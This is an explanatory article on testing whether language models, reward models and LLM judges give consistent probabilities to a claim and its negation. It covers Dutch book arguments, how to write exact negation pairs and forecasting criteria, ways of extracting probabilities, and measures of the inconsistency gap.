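# Asymmetric treatment of a claim and its negation in language models and reward models

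## What a consistent model would do

When someone asks a language model separately for the probability of a claim and of its negation, nothing guarantees that the two probabilities add up to 1. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) gives an example. Asked whether the evidence supports a certain claim, a model puts the probability of "supported" at 0.7. Asked separately about "not supported", with the same claim and evidence, it answers 0.6. Software that accepts any statement with a probability above 0.5 will accept both.

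Suppose a newspaper uses such a model to filter claims before publication. If the rule is to flag a claim when "not supported" gets more than 0.5, the filter flags this one. If the rule is instead to flag a claim unless "supported" gets more than 0.5, the same claim goes through. The model, evidence and threshold are the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on wording that the engineer probably chose without much thought.

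Researchers look for this asymmetry by asking about the same case from both ends and comparing the answers.

### The systems under test

The simplest subject is a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. It can answer a question by writing out a probability, or a researcher can get one from the probabilities the model computes for the words "yes" and "no". Some newer models return only a number. Jev, from the company TypeSafe, does this when given a description of a case and a yes-or-no question.

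A forecaster does the same for events that have not happened yet. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) defines a forecaster as any function from yes-or-no questions to numbers between 0 and 1. The forecasters in the paper were ordinary language models, with or without an instruction to reason step by step before answering.

Users never talk to a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. People or another AI system pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, and developers train the reward model to score the chosen response higher. They then train a chat model to produce responses that score highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, reports that InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and another 31,000 to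 train the language model with its scores. If a reward model favors responses that say "yes", the chat model can get higher scores by saying "yes".

The score itself is not a probability. Most reward models follow the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability that response $A$ beats response $B$ for prompt $q$:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B \mid q) = \sigma\big(r(q,A) - r(q,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

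A difference of 0.85 gives a probability of about 0.70. Adding ten points to both scores leaves that probability unchanged, so, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains, a single score has no meaning as a probability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the training objective ranks responses to the same prompt and does not establish that any of them is good. It therefore makes no sense to ask whether two raw scores sum to one.

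The test can be applied to the preference probabilities that the formula gives. Swapping the two responses reveals nothing about the model, because $\sigma(x) + \sigma(-x) = 1$ guarantees that the probability that $A$ beats $B$ and the probability that $B$ beats $A$ sum to one. Negating the question in the prompt is informative, because the formula doesn't guarantee a consistent result. If a reward model prefers "yes" to "no" with probability 0.7 for the prompt "Is the claim supported?", it should prefer "no" to "yes" with the same probability for "Is the claim unsupported?"

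An LLM judge is an ordinary language model used to evaluate responses. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) distinguishes direct assessment, in which the judge scores one response, from pairwise comparison, in which it picks the better of two. *CodeJudgeBench* (2025), a test of judges on programming tasks, divides the judge's input into the task, the response or responses, and a query specifying what to decide. An experimenter can therefore keep the task and both responses the same and change only the query, from "which is better?" to "which is worse?".

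### Why the two probabilities should sum to one

Call two questions about the same case a complement pair if exactly one of them must have the answer "yes". "Is the claim supported?" and "Is the claim not supported?" form such a pair. The requirement that their probabilities sum to one, complementarity, follows from two of the standard axioms of probability: a logical truth has probability 1, and the probability that one or the other of two incompatible statements holds is the sum of their probabilities. For any claim $A$,

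$$P(A \text{ or not-}A) = 1 \quad \text{because one of the two must hold,}$$
$$P(A \text{ or not-}A) = P(A) + P(\text{not-}A) \quad \text{because they cannot both hold.}$$

So $P(A) + P(\text{not-}A) = 1$. A model that gives 0.7 to "supported" should give 0.3 to "not supported". The pair in the example sums to 1.3, which is 0.3 too high.

The classic argument that a model should obey the probability axioms comes from betting. It treats each probability as the price at which the model would buy a bet that pays $1 if the statement is true. If the model assigns 0.70 to a claim and 0.60 to its negation, a bettor can sell it both bets for $1.30. Exactly one of the statements is true, so the bettor pays out $1.00 and keeps $0.30 either way. A supplement in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the same argument with 0.51 on each side, where the bettor's profit is two cents.

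When the probabilities given to a claim and its negation sum to less than one, the bettor buys both bets instead of selling them. *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism* (Pettigrew, 2018) describes a man who is 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow and 20% confident that it will not. The bettor can buy both bets from him for 0.80 and will receive 1.00 whether or not it rains.

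Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and the argument goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. De Finetti called probabilities coherent when no Dutch book against them exists. His theorem states that probabilities are coherent exactly when at least one probability distribution agrees with all of them. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes this theorem as a basis for testing AI systems. The guaranteed profit is zero exactly when the probabilities are coherent, so researchers can use its size as a measure of incoherence.

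A language model has no money to lose. Even for people the loss is only potential, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* stresses, because someone with incoherent beliefs can decline to bet, or can meet a bookmaker who takes the wrong side of every bet and guarantees them a gain. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) therefore treats the profit as a measurement rather than a financial return.

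A harder objection is that the numbers need not be prices. Wroński and Godziszewski (2017), in *The Stubborn Non-probabilist*, imagine a friend who divides each number by the sum of its pair before betting. In the running example, 0.7 and 0.6 become about 0.54 and 0.46, which sum to one and leave the bettor nothing to exploit. This works for a single pair but can fail for larger sets. If three mutually exclusive outcomes get 1/3 each and every combination of two gets 1/2, the friend's prices for the three single outcomes are 2/5 each, which add up to 6/5.

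Pettigrew sympathizes with the friend's side, because someone who gives 0.99 to both a claim and its negation would be foolish to pay £98 for a bet that returns £100 if the claim is true. But Pettigrew also describes two people who both give zero to "it will not rain", while one gives 0.01 to rain and the other 0.99. If only the relative size of the two numbers counts, both people must be willing to pay nearly the full stake for a bet on rain, which looks plainly wrong for the person who gives rain only 0.01.

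The dispute matters less for software than it might seem. The newspaper's filter compares a single stated probability with 0.5. It has no second number to divide by, so it acts on that probability as it stands, as the betting argument assumes.

Another argument for coherence, which Pettigrew traces to Rosenkrantz and Joyce, doesn't involve betting. For any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set is closer to the truth in every possible outcome. Suppose a model assigns 0.7 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation, and closeness is measured by squared error. The total error is $0.3^2 + 0.6^2 = 0.45$ if the claim is supported and $0.7^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.65$ if it is not. Subtracting 0.15 from each probability gives 0.55 and 0.45, which lowers the error in both cases, to 0.405 and 0.605.

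### Negations, paraphrases and reversed choices

Complementarity is easy to mix up with two other requirements, partly because experimenters test all of them by rewording a question.

| Change to the question | Example | Consistent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | "The claim is supported" becomes "The claim is not supported" | 0.7 becomes 0.3 |
| Paraphrase | "The claim is supported" becomes "The evidence backs the claim" | 0.7 stays 0.7 |
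| Reversed choice | "Which answer is better?" becomes "Which answer is worse?" | A becomes B |

Paleka and colleagues check negations and paraphrases as separate rules, with good reason. A model that answers 0.7 to every question passes every paraphrase test but fails complementarity on every pair. A model whose answers change substantially with any rewording will usually fail both, so its failure on negations is little evidence of a problem specific to negation. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, put the two in different categories for a similar reason. The probability axioms constrain how the probabilities of different claims relate, whereas paraphrase tests check whether a model's probability depends on the claim or on its wording.

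Reverse framing asks which of two answers is worse instead of which is better, and often involves no probabilities. A judge that names A as the better answer should name B as the worse one, provided that it must choose and both questions use the same standard. If it names A both times, at least one verdict is wrong by the judge's own standard. If the order of the answers is swapped instead, a consistent judge should pick the same answer as before, even if that answer's label has changed.

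### Coherence, calibration and accuracy

Developers who evaluate a model's probabilities mostly check calibration, which means that about 70% of the statements the model gives a probability of 0.7 should turn out true. Accuracy, in its simplest form, is the share of correct decisions when the model accepts every statement it gives a probability above 0.5. Coherence depends only on whether the model's probabilities are consistent with each other, not on the facts. A model can do well on any one of these measures without doing well on the other two.

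Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who puts probability one on a single precise outcome, such as every stock rising by exactly 150%. This forecaster's probabilities are perfectly coherent but hopeless as forecasts.

Calibration alone does not make a model consistent. Suppose five of ten claims are supported. Asked whether each claim is supported, the model always answers 0.5. Asked whether each is not supported, it answers 0.6 for five claims, three of which are unsupported, and 0.4 for the other five, two of which are unsupported. Each probability matches the actual frequency, so a calibration report on either wording, or on both together, would show no error. Yet the two answers for each claim sum to 1.1 or 0.9 instead of 1, with the differences canceling on average, and the model's decisions are barely better than a coin toss.

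A model can be accurate without being consistent or calibrated. For example, a model that assigns a probability of 0.6 to every true statement and 0.1 to every false one classifies every statement correctly at a threshold of 0.5. But its probabilities for a claim and its negation sum to 0.7 rather than 1, and the statements it rates at 0.6 are true every time instead of six times in ten.

Matta and colleagues give the example of a model that gets 70% of a set of questions right and assigns a confidence of 0.7 to every answer. The model is perfectly calibrated on that set, but its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong.

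### Testing without an answer key

Unlike calibration and accuracy, complementarity can be tested without knowing the right answers, which is its main attraction. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, built their method around tasks where the right answer is missing but a model's answers can still contradict each other. One was forecasting, where the right answer does not exist yet. Another was legal judgment, including bail decisions. If a court keeps a suspect in jail, nobody will learn whether that person would have committed another crime, and people may disagree about the right decision in any case.

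Researchers can check forecasts for consistency without knowing the outcome, so they can test models on events years away. Paleka and colleagues assembled 3,000 consistency checks on forecasts that resolve in 2028. Andrews and Sarkar scored models on forecasts of a stock's return on a single trading day ten years away. The checks are also easy to produce, since a program can generate the related questions in bulk.

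Some evidence suggests that incoherence also indicates mistakes. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven leading models on a related rule, the law of total probability, which requires the probability of an event to equal the average of its probabilities under each possible condition, weighted by how likely each condition is. Persistent incoherence on an item was a sign that the model's answer to it was inaccurate.

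When a model fails the test, at least one of its answers is wrong, but the test doesn't show which. A claim scored at 0.7, with its negation at 0.6, may be well supported or baseless. The fault may lie in what the model has learned or in how the researcher extracted the number, and Matta and colleagues build their framework around this ambiguity.

A model that gives 0.99 to a falsehood and 0.01 to its negation satisfies complementarity exactly, so passing the test does not show that a model is accurate. A model can also pass on every pair and still be incoherent across a larger set. For example, it could give 0.5 to each of three mutually exclusive labels and 0.5 to each of their negations, and the probabilities of the three labels would then sum to 1.5. Li and colleagues describe a system that would pass every check they ran without reading the item. In their experiment, exactly one of three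 labels applies to each item, and the system answers 1/3 to every "is it this label?" and 2/3 to every "is it not this label?" They therefore also compared the models' top-rated labels with reference answers, which the consistency checks had not used.

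## Writing pairs that are exact opposites

Complementarity applies only when every possible case makes exactly one of the two statements true. Many pairs that look like opposites don't meet that condition, and even a coherent model will fail a test that uses them. To check a pair, the writer looks for a case that makes both statements true, and then for a case that makes both false. If either exists, the writer has to change the pair.

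### "Not good" and "bad"

The exact opposite, or contradictory, of "The answer is good" is "The answer is not good", which is true whenever the original is false. "The answer is bad" is a contrary, meaning that it and the original can't both be true but can both be false, as when the answer is mediocre. A coherent model could give "good" a probability of 0.3 and "bad" a probability of 0.2, leaving 0.5 for everything in between, so a sum of 0.5 wouldn't indicate a fault.

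*Thunder-NUBench* (Lee et al., 2025), a benchmark in which models must pick out the true negation of a sentence, gives the example of a person born in France and a person born in Italy. Nobody can be both, but someone born in Japan is neither. The paper also separates antonyms with no middle ground, such as "alive" and "dead", from antonyms with one, such as "happy" and "unhappy". A writer who wants to avoid the word "not" can therefore safely replace "not alive" with "dead", but "unhappy" is too strong a replacement for "not happy".

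Even "not good" may not be read as the exact opposite of "good", because in ordinary English it often means "bad". A numerical threshold avoids this ambiguity. If every answer gets a score, exactly one of "The answer scores at least 7 out of 10" and "The answer scores below 7 out of 10" is true.

### What the "not" covers

A negation has to reverse the whole statement, but a "not" in the wrong place reverses only part of it. The last two rows below follow So and colleagues' rules for "and" and "or".

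| Statement | Faulty opposite | Case that breaks the pair | Exact opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the suppliers replied | All the suppliers did not reply (read as "none replied") | Half of them replied | Not all the suppliers replied |
| A supplier replied | A supplier did not reply | One replied and another did not | No supplier replied |
| The guest paid the bill and left a tip | The guest paid the bill and left no tip | The guest did neither | The guest did not pay the bill, or did not leave a tip |
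| She will call or write | She will not call, or she will not write | She calls but does not write | She will neither call nor write |

Such mistakes get into published data. Asher and Bhar (2024), in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, examined sentence pairs to which other researchers had added negations by hand. In one pair, the dataset listed "A woman with tattoos does not chain her bike to a post" as contradicting a description of a tattooed woman chaining her bicycle to a signpost, but both could be true if there were a second tattooed woman nearby. Asher and Bhar repaired the sentence by starting it with either "No woman with tattoos" or "The woman with tattoos".

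The second repair works only because the description has already introduced the woman. A phrase with "the" usually presupposes that the thing it describes exists, and a "not" later in the sentence doesn't remove that presupposition. "The company's second factory opened in May" and "The company's second factory did not open in May" are a poor pair if the company may have only one factory, because if it does, neither sentence is clearly true. The writer can state in both questions that there is a second factory, or use "It is not the case that the company has a second factory that opened in May" as the negation.

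Negating a subordinate clause can also fail to produce an exact opposite. So and colleagues list "She stayed inside because it was not raining" as only a local negation of "She stayed inside because it was raining". If she went out, both are false. Moving the "not" to the main verb gives "She did not stay inside because it was raining", which could mean that she went out or that she stayed in for another reason. "It is not true that she stayed inside because it was raining" covers both possibilities.

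### Turning the statements into questions

Li and colleagues asked about a negation with "Is it true that the label is not X?" instead of the more obvious "Is the claim not supported?" English speakers often ask questions of the second kind when they expect the positive answer, as in "Isn't that your car?", so a "yes" could mean that the claim is supported. The positive question also began with "Is it true that", so it differs from the negative one by one word.

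Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, also matched the grammar of questions and their negations. Negating "Who influenced the field?" adds the verb "did", as in "Who did not influence the field?", so they changed the original to "Who did influence the field?" This sounds slightly odd, but it means the extra verb can't explain a difference between the answers.

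Negating a question can create a double negative. The possible answers in PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, are "yes", "no" and "maybe", so Li and colleagues renamed them "affirmative", "negative" and "inconclusive" to avoid questions like "Is the label not no?" If the original statement already contains a negation, removing it is usually cleaner than adding another.

### Forecasting questions

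A forecasting question usually comes with resolution criteria, the rules that decide whether it resolves as "yes" or "no". The negated question needs criteria that give the opposite result in every case.

Paleka and colleagues reproduce a question from the forecasting site Metaculus titled "Will SpaceX land people on Mars before 2030?", but its criteria accept a landing on or before December 31, 2030. If someone negates the question using the title's deadline, the start of 2030, a landing in June 2030 makes both questions resolve as "yes". The original's title and criteria need to give the same deadline before anyone negates it.

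The same criteria require that the crew arrive alive and go out onto the surface at least once. If the negated question resolves as "yes" only when nobody lands, then both questions resolve as "no" for a crew that lands safely but never leaves the spacecraft. To be an exact opposite, the negated question must resolve as "yes" whenever any of the original conditions fails.

Default rules are easier to miss. Another of Paleka and colleagues' questions, about a Russian crewed mission to the Moon, resolves as "no" if public information is unclear. The negated question has to resolve as "yes" in that case, because if the writer copies the rule unchanged, both questions resolve as "no".

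The Metaculus *question writing* guide advises writers to consider how the criteria would work if something unexpected happened. It also recommends asking about well-defined facts. It calls "When will the United States collapse?" a poor question and prefers one about the country's score in a named report. Vague terms are especially harmful in a complement pair, because whoever resolves the questions can interpret the same term differently in the original and the negation.

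Some questions are cancelled and never get a result, as when Metaculus annulled *How many people will step down of OpenAI's Executives*. If a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that the site will cancel a yes-or-no question, they might give 0.6 to "yes" on the original and 0.3 to "yes" on the negation. These answers are coherent even though they sum to 0.9. To make them sum to 1, the question writer should give both questions the same cancellation rules and tell the forecaster to assume that no cancellation occurs. The two answers should then be about 0.67 and 0.33.

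Conditional questions have a similar gap, since Paleka and colleagues allow them to end without a "yes" or "no" when the condition fails. "If it rains, will the organizers cancel the match?" then pairs with "If it rains, will the organizers go ahead with the match?" So and colleagues' rule for "if" gives a different opposite, "It will rain and the organizers will not cancel the match", because they treat "if" as formal logic does, counting the statement as true whenever it stays dry. Mixing the two readings makes consistent forecasts look inconsistent. If the chance of rain is 0.2 and the chance of cancellation given rain is 0.9, a forecaster will probably answer 0.9 to the conditional question and 0.02 to So and colleagues' opposite, which add up to 0.92 instead of 1.

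### Letting a model write and check the pairs

Thousands of pairs are too many to write by hand. In Paleka and colleagues' pipeline, GPT-4o writes the title and criteria of the negated question, and ordinary code sets its date. A second model call then compares the two sets of criteria and rejects the pair if one isn't the negation of the other.

The checking prompt can include accepted and rejected examples with reasons. Paleka and colleagues did this for a related rule, that one statement must follow from another. In their prompt, one example is accepted when it changes the definition of an epidemic from more than 15 infections per 100,000 people to more than 10. Another is rejected because it replaces the figure with "a large number of people", which makes the definition vaguer without properly loosening it.

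Yoon and colleagues wrote their negations with grammatical rules instead. A program found the verb to negate, inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means", and checked that nothing else had changed. This check didn't show whether the new question had the intended meaning, so they then used a model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to judge whether each question was grammatical, unambiguous and a negation of the whole original. It rejected 17% of 126,756 pairs, mostly for failing to negate the whole original, and "never" appeared in 84% of those failures. For example, "What is never the capital of India?" covers all of history as well as the present.

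People found these judgments hard too. Three of the researchers checked 240 pairs, and all three agreed on the scope of the negation in only 77%. The model matched the majority on scope in 85%. Across all three criteria, Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement due to chance, was 0.33, partly because people passed nearly everything. Yoon and colleagues concluded that the model was stricter than they were, especially about "never".

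For a test set, rejecting a good pair does less harm than accepting a faulty one, which will look like an inconsistency in every model. People should therefore read a sample of the accepted pairs. It also makes sense to check the pairs with a different model from the one under test, because a model that misreads "not" may approve the same pairs it will later get wrong.

### When a reversed choice is a true opposite

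"Is A better than B?" and "Is A worse than B?" are contraries, because the answer to both is no when A and B are equally good. The exact opposite, or contradictory, of the first question is "Is A no better than B?"

The same problem affects "Which is better?" and "Which is worse?" A judge that sees no difference between two answers, and picks the first whenever it can't decide, will pick the first both times. Forcing a choice hides the tie, so a better design offers "equal" as an answer to both questions. A judge that answers "equal" to one should also answer "equal" to the other. Both questions must also use the same standard. "Which is better written?" should be paired with "Which is worse written?", since a plain "Which is worse?" may lead the judge to count factual errors as well.

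Asking which option is worst is a weaker test of consistency when there are three or more options. A judge that names A as the best of three can name either B or C as the worst, and contradicts itself only if it names A again.

Open questions provide even less constraint. "There is always something going on" is a reasonable reply to both "What is the best thing about living in a big city?" and "What is the worst thing?", so a reward model can score it highly for both without being inconsistent. But "Madrid" can't correctly answer both "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?", which is why Yoon and colleagues could count repeated answers as errors. These two questions aren't a complement pair either, because the second has countless correct answers. They become one if both ask about the same candidate answer, as in "Is it true that Madrid is the capital of Spain?"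 and "Is it true that Madrid is not the capital of Spain?"

### Controls

Paraphrasing a statement shows how much a model's answer changes when only the wording does. Suppose a model gives 0.7 to a statement, 0.6 to a paraphrase and 0.4 to the negation. The statement and its negation sum to 1.1 instead of 1, but the paraphrase alone changed the answer by 0.1, so sensitivity to wording could explain the whole excess. The paraphrase should be about as small an edit as the negation, since a complete rewrite could change the answer much more than one added word. Li and colleagues did not include a paraphrase control in their three-label study, and they acknowledge that some of what they measured may be sensitivity to wording.

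Experimenters can also edit the evidence instead of the question. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026) describes *CondaQA*, a benchmark that pairs each question with four versions of a passage: an original that contains a negation, a paraphrase, an edit that changes the scope of the negation, and an edit that removes it.

Another control is to write the opposite without the word "not". If exactly one of the labels X, Y and Z applies, "The label is either Y or Z" is true in the same cases as "The label is not X". A model that gives too little probability to both sentences probably has trouble with more than the word "not". The control is invalid if a fourth label is possible, so the question has to state that X, Y and Z are the only labels.

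Some labels already mean that something is false. "The label is not contradiction" is effectively a double negative, and a model may misread it for that reason alone. Li and colleagues repeated their comparison without the labels "contradiction" and "negative".

### One item from claim to test set

In one of Li and colleagues' items, the claim is "Routine screening has no impact on substance abuse prevention". The evidence given is that screening will require emergency clinicians to feel responsible for dealing with substance abuse.

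"Does the evidence show that the claim is true?" and "Does the evidence show that the claim is false?" are contraries, not exact opposites, because the answer to both is no when the evidence is inconclusive. Of 100 people who labeled one such item, 37 thought the evidence was inconclusive, 60 thought it contradicted the claim, and 3 thought it proved the claim.

Every question therefore starts by defining three labels and stating that exactly one applies. "Entailment" means the claim is definitely true given the evidence, "contradiction" means it is definitely false, and "neutral" means it could be either. The questions about "neutral" are below, with a paraphrase added to Li and colleagues' set. The last column shows what a model would answer if its probabilities matched the 100 people's votes.

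| Purpose | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Is it true that the label is neutral? | 0.37 |
| Paraphrase | Is it correct that the label is neutral? | 0.37 |
| Negation | Is it true that the label is not neutral? | 0.63 |
| Disjunction | Is it true that the label is either entailment or contradiction? | 0.63 |
| Choice | Which label applies? | 0.37 for neutral, 0.03 for entailment, 0.60 for contradiction |

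A model passes if its answers are consistent with each other, even if they differ from the voters'. If it answers 0.2 to the original, it should answer 0.2 to the paraphrase, 0.8 to the negation and the disjunction, and give "neutral" 0.2 in the choice question. The test has 13 questions, with the first four written for each of the three labels and the choice question asked once. The experimenter sends each question separately so that the model can't see its earlier answers, and analyzes the results with and without the "contradiction" pair.

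## Reading the answers and measuring the gap

A language model's probability for a statement depends partly on how the experimenter extracts it. Li and colleagues found that, for the same model, the probabilities of a claim and its negation summed to more than one with one extraction method, or readout, and to less than one with another. An experimenter therefore has to use the same readout for a claim and its negation, and report it with the results.

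### First-token probabilities

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute a probability for every possible next token before writing one. Li and colleagues ended each question with an instruction to answer "yes" or "no" in one word, then looked at the probabilities for the first token of the reply. They found every version of "yes" and "no" among the 100 most probable tokens, ignoring capitals and spaces, and added up the probabilities for each word.

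Suppose "Yes" has a probability of 0.50, "yes" has 0.06 and "No" has 0.24. The other 0.20 goes to tokens such as "The", which would begin a longer reply. The three answer words add up to 0.80, and "Yes" and "yes" together make up 0.56 of that, so the probability of a yes answer is 0.56 divided by 0.80, or 0.7.

That division hides the total probability of the two answer words. If "yes" had 0.035 and "no" had 0.015, the result would still be 0.7, even though the model would start its reply with something else 95% of the time. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the median total was 0.97, but for questions of the form "Is the label either X or Y?", 30% of the totals were below 0.8. Leaving those out reduced the average absolute gap between a label and its "either X or Y" opposite from 0.34 to 0.28. It's therefore worth recording the total for every question and repeating the analysis without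 the low ones.

Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable*, could get probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens from OpenAI and DeepSeek. If "no" isn't among them, the calculation gives "yes" a probability of 1.

The method also doesn't suit models that reason in writing before they answer, because their first token only begins the reasoning. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that such a model has no well-defined answer probability until it commits to an answer, and that the signal saturates once it has written the answer. To work around this with Gemini Flash 3, the experimenters cut off the reasoning at 90% of its length and asked for an answer. Accuracy did not differ significantly from accuracy after the full reasoning.

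### Written numbers

Asking for a written probability works with almost any model. Li and colleagues asked for one number for "yes" and one for "no", then divided each by their sum. This makes the two numbers in a reply add up to one, but it doesn't enforce complementarity, which requires the "yes" probabilities from separate questions about a claim and its negation to add up to one.

Models' confidence ratings cluster on certain round numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, had six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rate their confidence in their answers from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those.

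In Li and colleagues' experiment, 70% of the written probabilities were either 0.95 or 0.05. A model that used only those two numbers would have a gap of zero whenever it gave one to a claim and the other to its negation, and a gap of 0.9 in one direction or the other whenever it gave both the same number. The average gap would then measure only outright contradictions, not smaller inconsistencies.

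If token probabilities are available, the experimenter can recover some of the lost detail. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) uses the probabilities the model gave to the alternatives for each digit, not just the number it wrote, which increased the number of distinct values from at most 12 to at least 630. Changing the scale is simpler. Dai and Wang found that ratings from 0 to 20 distinguished right answers from wrong ones more efficiently than ratings from 0 to 100. However, each point on the 0 to 20 scale is a step of 0.05 in probability, which is rather coarse for measuring small gaps.

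A more basic mistake is to confuse the probability of "yes" with confidence in the chosen answer. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun, Sun and Geng, 2026) argues that written confidence has a reputation for being unreliable partly because of this confusion. A model that answers "yes" to a claim with 95% confidence and "no" to its negation with 95% confidence is consistent. Adding the two confidences gives 1.9, which is 0.9 more than the 1 expected of a consistent model. But a "no" with 95% confidence is a "yes" probability of 0.05, so the correct sum is 1 and the gap is zero.

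### Repeated samples

The experimenter can also ask the same question many times, in separate conversations, and use the share of "yes" answers as the probability. This suits reasoning models, since each sample can include the full reasoning.

Sampling error is large unless there are many samples. Matta and colleagues drew 16 answers per question, which gives a share whose true value is 0.7 a standard error of $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3/16}$, or about 0.11. A coherent model with true shares of 0.7 and 0.3 would show an average absolute gap of about 0.13 from sampling error alone. Reducing that average to 0.01 would take about 2,700 samples of each question.

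The result also depends on temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. At temperature 1, the share of one-word "yes" answers approaches the first-token probability as the number of samples grows. At 0.5, the sampler squares the token probabilities and rescales them, which exaggerates any preference. Probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6 become about 0.84 and 0.69, so the gap grows from 0.3 to 0.54 even though the model hasn't changed.

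Even with more samples, the share measures how often a model says something, not how likely the model takes it to be. When Toney-Wails and Wails asked GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model to flip a coin, each answered "heads" all ten times, with token probabilities close to 1. Matta and colleagues explicitly assume that sampling frequencies match beliefs, and using first-token probabilities to measure belief requires a similar assumption. A model that always gives its best guess will have a share of 1 for a claim and 0 for its negation, whether it considers the claim 51% or 99% likely.

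Research hasn't settled which readout is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) describes studies that favor written numbers, token probabilities or repeated samples, and shows that the readout that ranks best can change with the method of comparison even when the answers stay the same. When testing a product, it makes sense to use the same readout as the product.

### Four measures of the gap

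Let $p$ be the probability given to a claim and $n$ the probability given to its negation. The table shows four measures for $p = 0.7$ and $n = 0.6$, using natural logarithms.

| Measure | Formula | Result | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed gap | $p + n - 1$ | +0.3 | Whether to correct a general lean toward "yes" or "no" |
| Absolute gap | $\lvert p + n - 1 \rvert$ | 0.3 | Whether to use the probabilities in cost calculations |
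| Same-side rate | Share of pairs with $(p-0.5)(n-0.5) > 0$ | This pair counts | Whether to accept or reject statements at 0.5 |
| Log-odds gap | $\log\frac{p}{1-p} + \log\frac{n}{1-n}$ | 1.25 | Whether to rely on probabilities close to 0 or 1 |

The average signed gap shows the direction of a bias but can hide inconsistency. If another pair gets 0.4 and 0.3, its signed gap is −0.3, which cancels the +0.3 from the first pair. The average signed gap is then zero, although the average absolute gap is still 0.3.

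When software multiplies a probability by a cost to get an expected loss, the absolute gap changes the result by the gap times the cost. Suppose publishing a claim would cost a newspaper $10,000 if the claim is unsupported, and a model gives a probability of 0.6 to "not supported" and 0.7 to "supported". The expected loss is $6,000 using the first probability but $3,000 using the second, which implies a 0.3 probability that the claim is unsupported.

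For a filter that only accepts or rejects, the same-side rate matters more than the gap. Probabilities of 0.51 and 0.52 have a gap of only 0.03, but the filter accepts both statements. With 0.95 and 0.40, the gap is 0.35, but the filter accepts only one, as it should. If the threshold is 0.9 instead, rejecting both statements no longer shows inconsistency, because a coherent model could answer 0.7 and 0.3. Accepting both would still be a contradiction.

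The log-odds gap is useful for rare events. Suppose a model gives a dangerous drug interaction a probability of 0.001 and its absence 0.99, which implies a risk of 0.01. The absolute gap is only 0.009, but the two risk estimates differ by a factor of ten, and the log-odds gap is −2.3. Because log-odds are infinite at 0 and 1, Li and colleagues first raised any probability below 0.01 to 0.01 and lowered any above 0.99 to 0.99. In the drug example, this would raise 0.001 to 0.01 and erase the gap, so anyone studying rare events needs limits closer to 0 and 1.

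### Measuring the gap by betting

The bettor from the opening example made $0.30 by selling two $1 bets. To compare sets of different sizes, Andrews and Sarkar limit the total stake to one unit. For a complement pair, the bettor puts half a unit on each statement, so the guaranteed profit is

$$\frac{\lvert p + n - 1 \rvert}{2}$$

With 0.7 and 0.6, the bettor sells two half-unit bets for 0.35 and 0.30, pays out 0.50 whichever statement is true, and keeps 0.15.

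Andrews and Sarkar prove that this profit also equals the distance to the nearest coherent probabilities, where distance is the largest change to any single probability. Here the nearest are 0.55 and 0.45, each 0.15 away. The same definition works for larger sets of events, where linear programming finds the best bets. In one of their examples, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two adjacent ranges of a stock's return but 0.8167 to the combined range. Staking a third of a unit on each of the three bets guarantees a profit of about 0.011. Adding events to a set can raise the profit but never lower it, so models should be compared on the same events.

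For a single pair, this profit depends only on the sum of the two probabilities. It is the same for 0.5 and 0.6 as for 0.89 and 0.01, because the absolute gap between the sum and 1 is 0.1 in both cases. Paleka and colleagues had earlier criticized the measures used by Fluri and colleagues for treating these two pairs alike, which they found counterintuitive for many applications.

Paleka and colleagues instead imagine a market that changes its prices as people trade. A trader who moves the price of a statement from $a$ to $b$ earns $\log b - \log a$ if the statement is true and $\log(1-b) - \log(1-a)$ if it is false. To exploit an incoherent pair, the trader moves the claim's price from $p$ to some $x$ and the negation's price from $n$ to $1-x$. The total profit is then

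$$2\log x - \log p - \log(1-n) \quad \text{if the claim is true,}$$
$$2\log(1-x) - \log(1-p) - \log n \quad \text{if it is false.}$$

Raising $x$ increases the first amount and reduces the second, so the trader guarantees the most by choosing the $x$ that makes them equal. Solving for $x$ and substituting it back gives

$$V(p,n) = -2\log\left(\sqrt{p(1-n)} + \sqrt{(1-p)n}\right)$$

For 0.7 and 0.6, the best $x$ is 0.555 and the guaranteed profit is 0.095. The other two pairs give

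$$V(0.5,\,0.6) = -2\log(0.4472 + 0.5477) \approx 0.010$$
$$V(0.89,\,0.01) = -2\log(0.9387 + 0.0332) \approx 0.057$$

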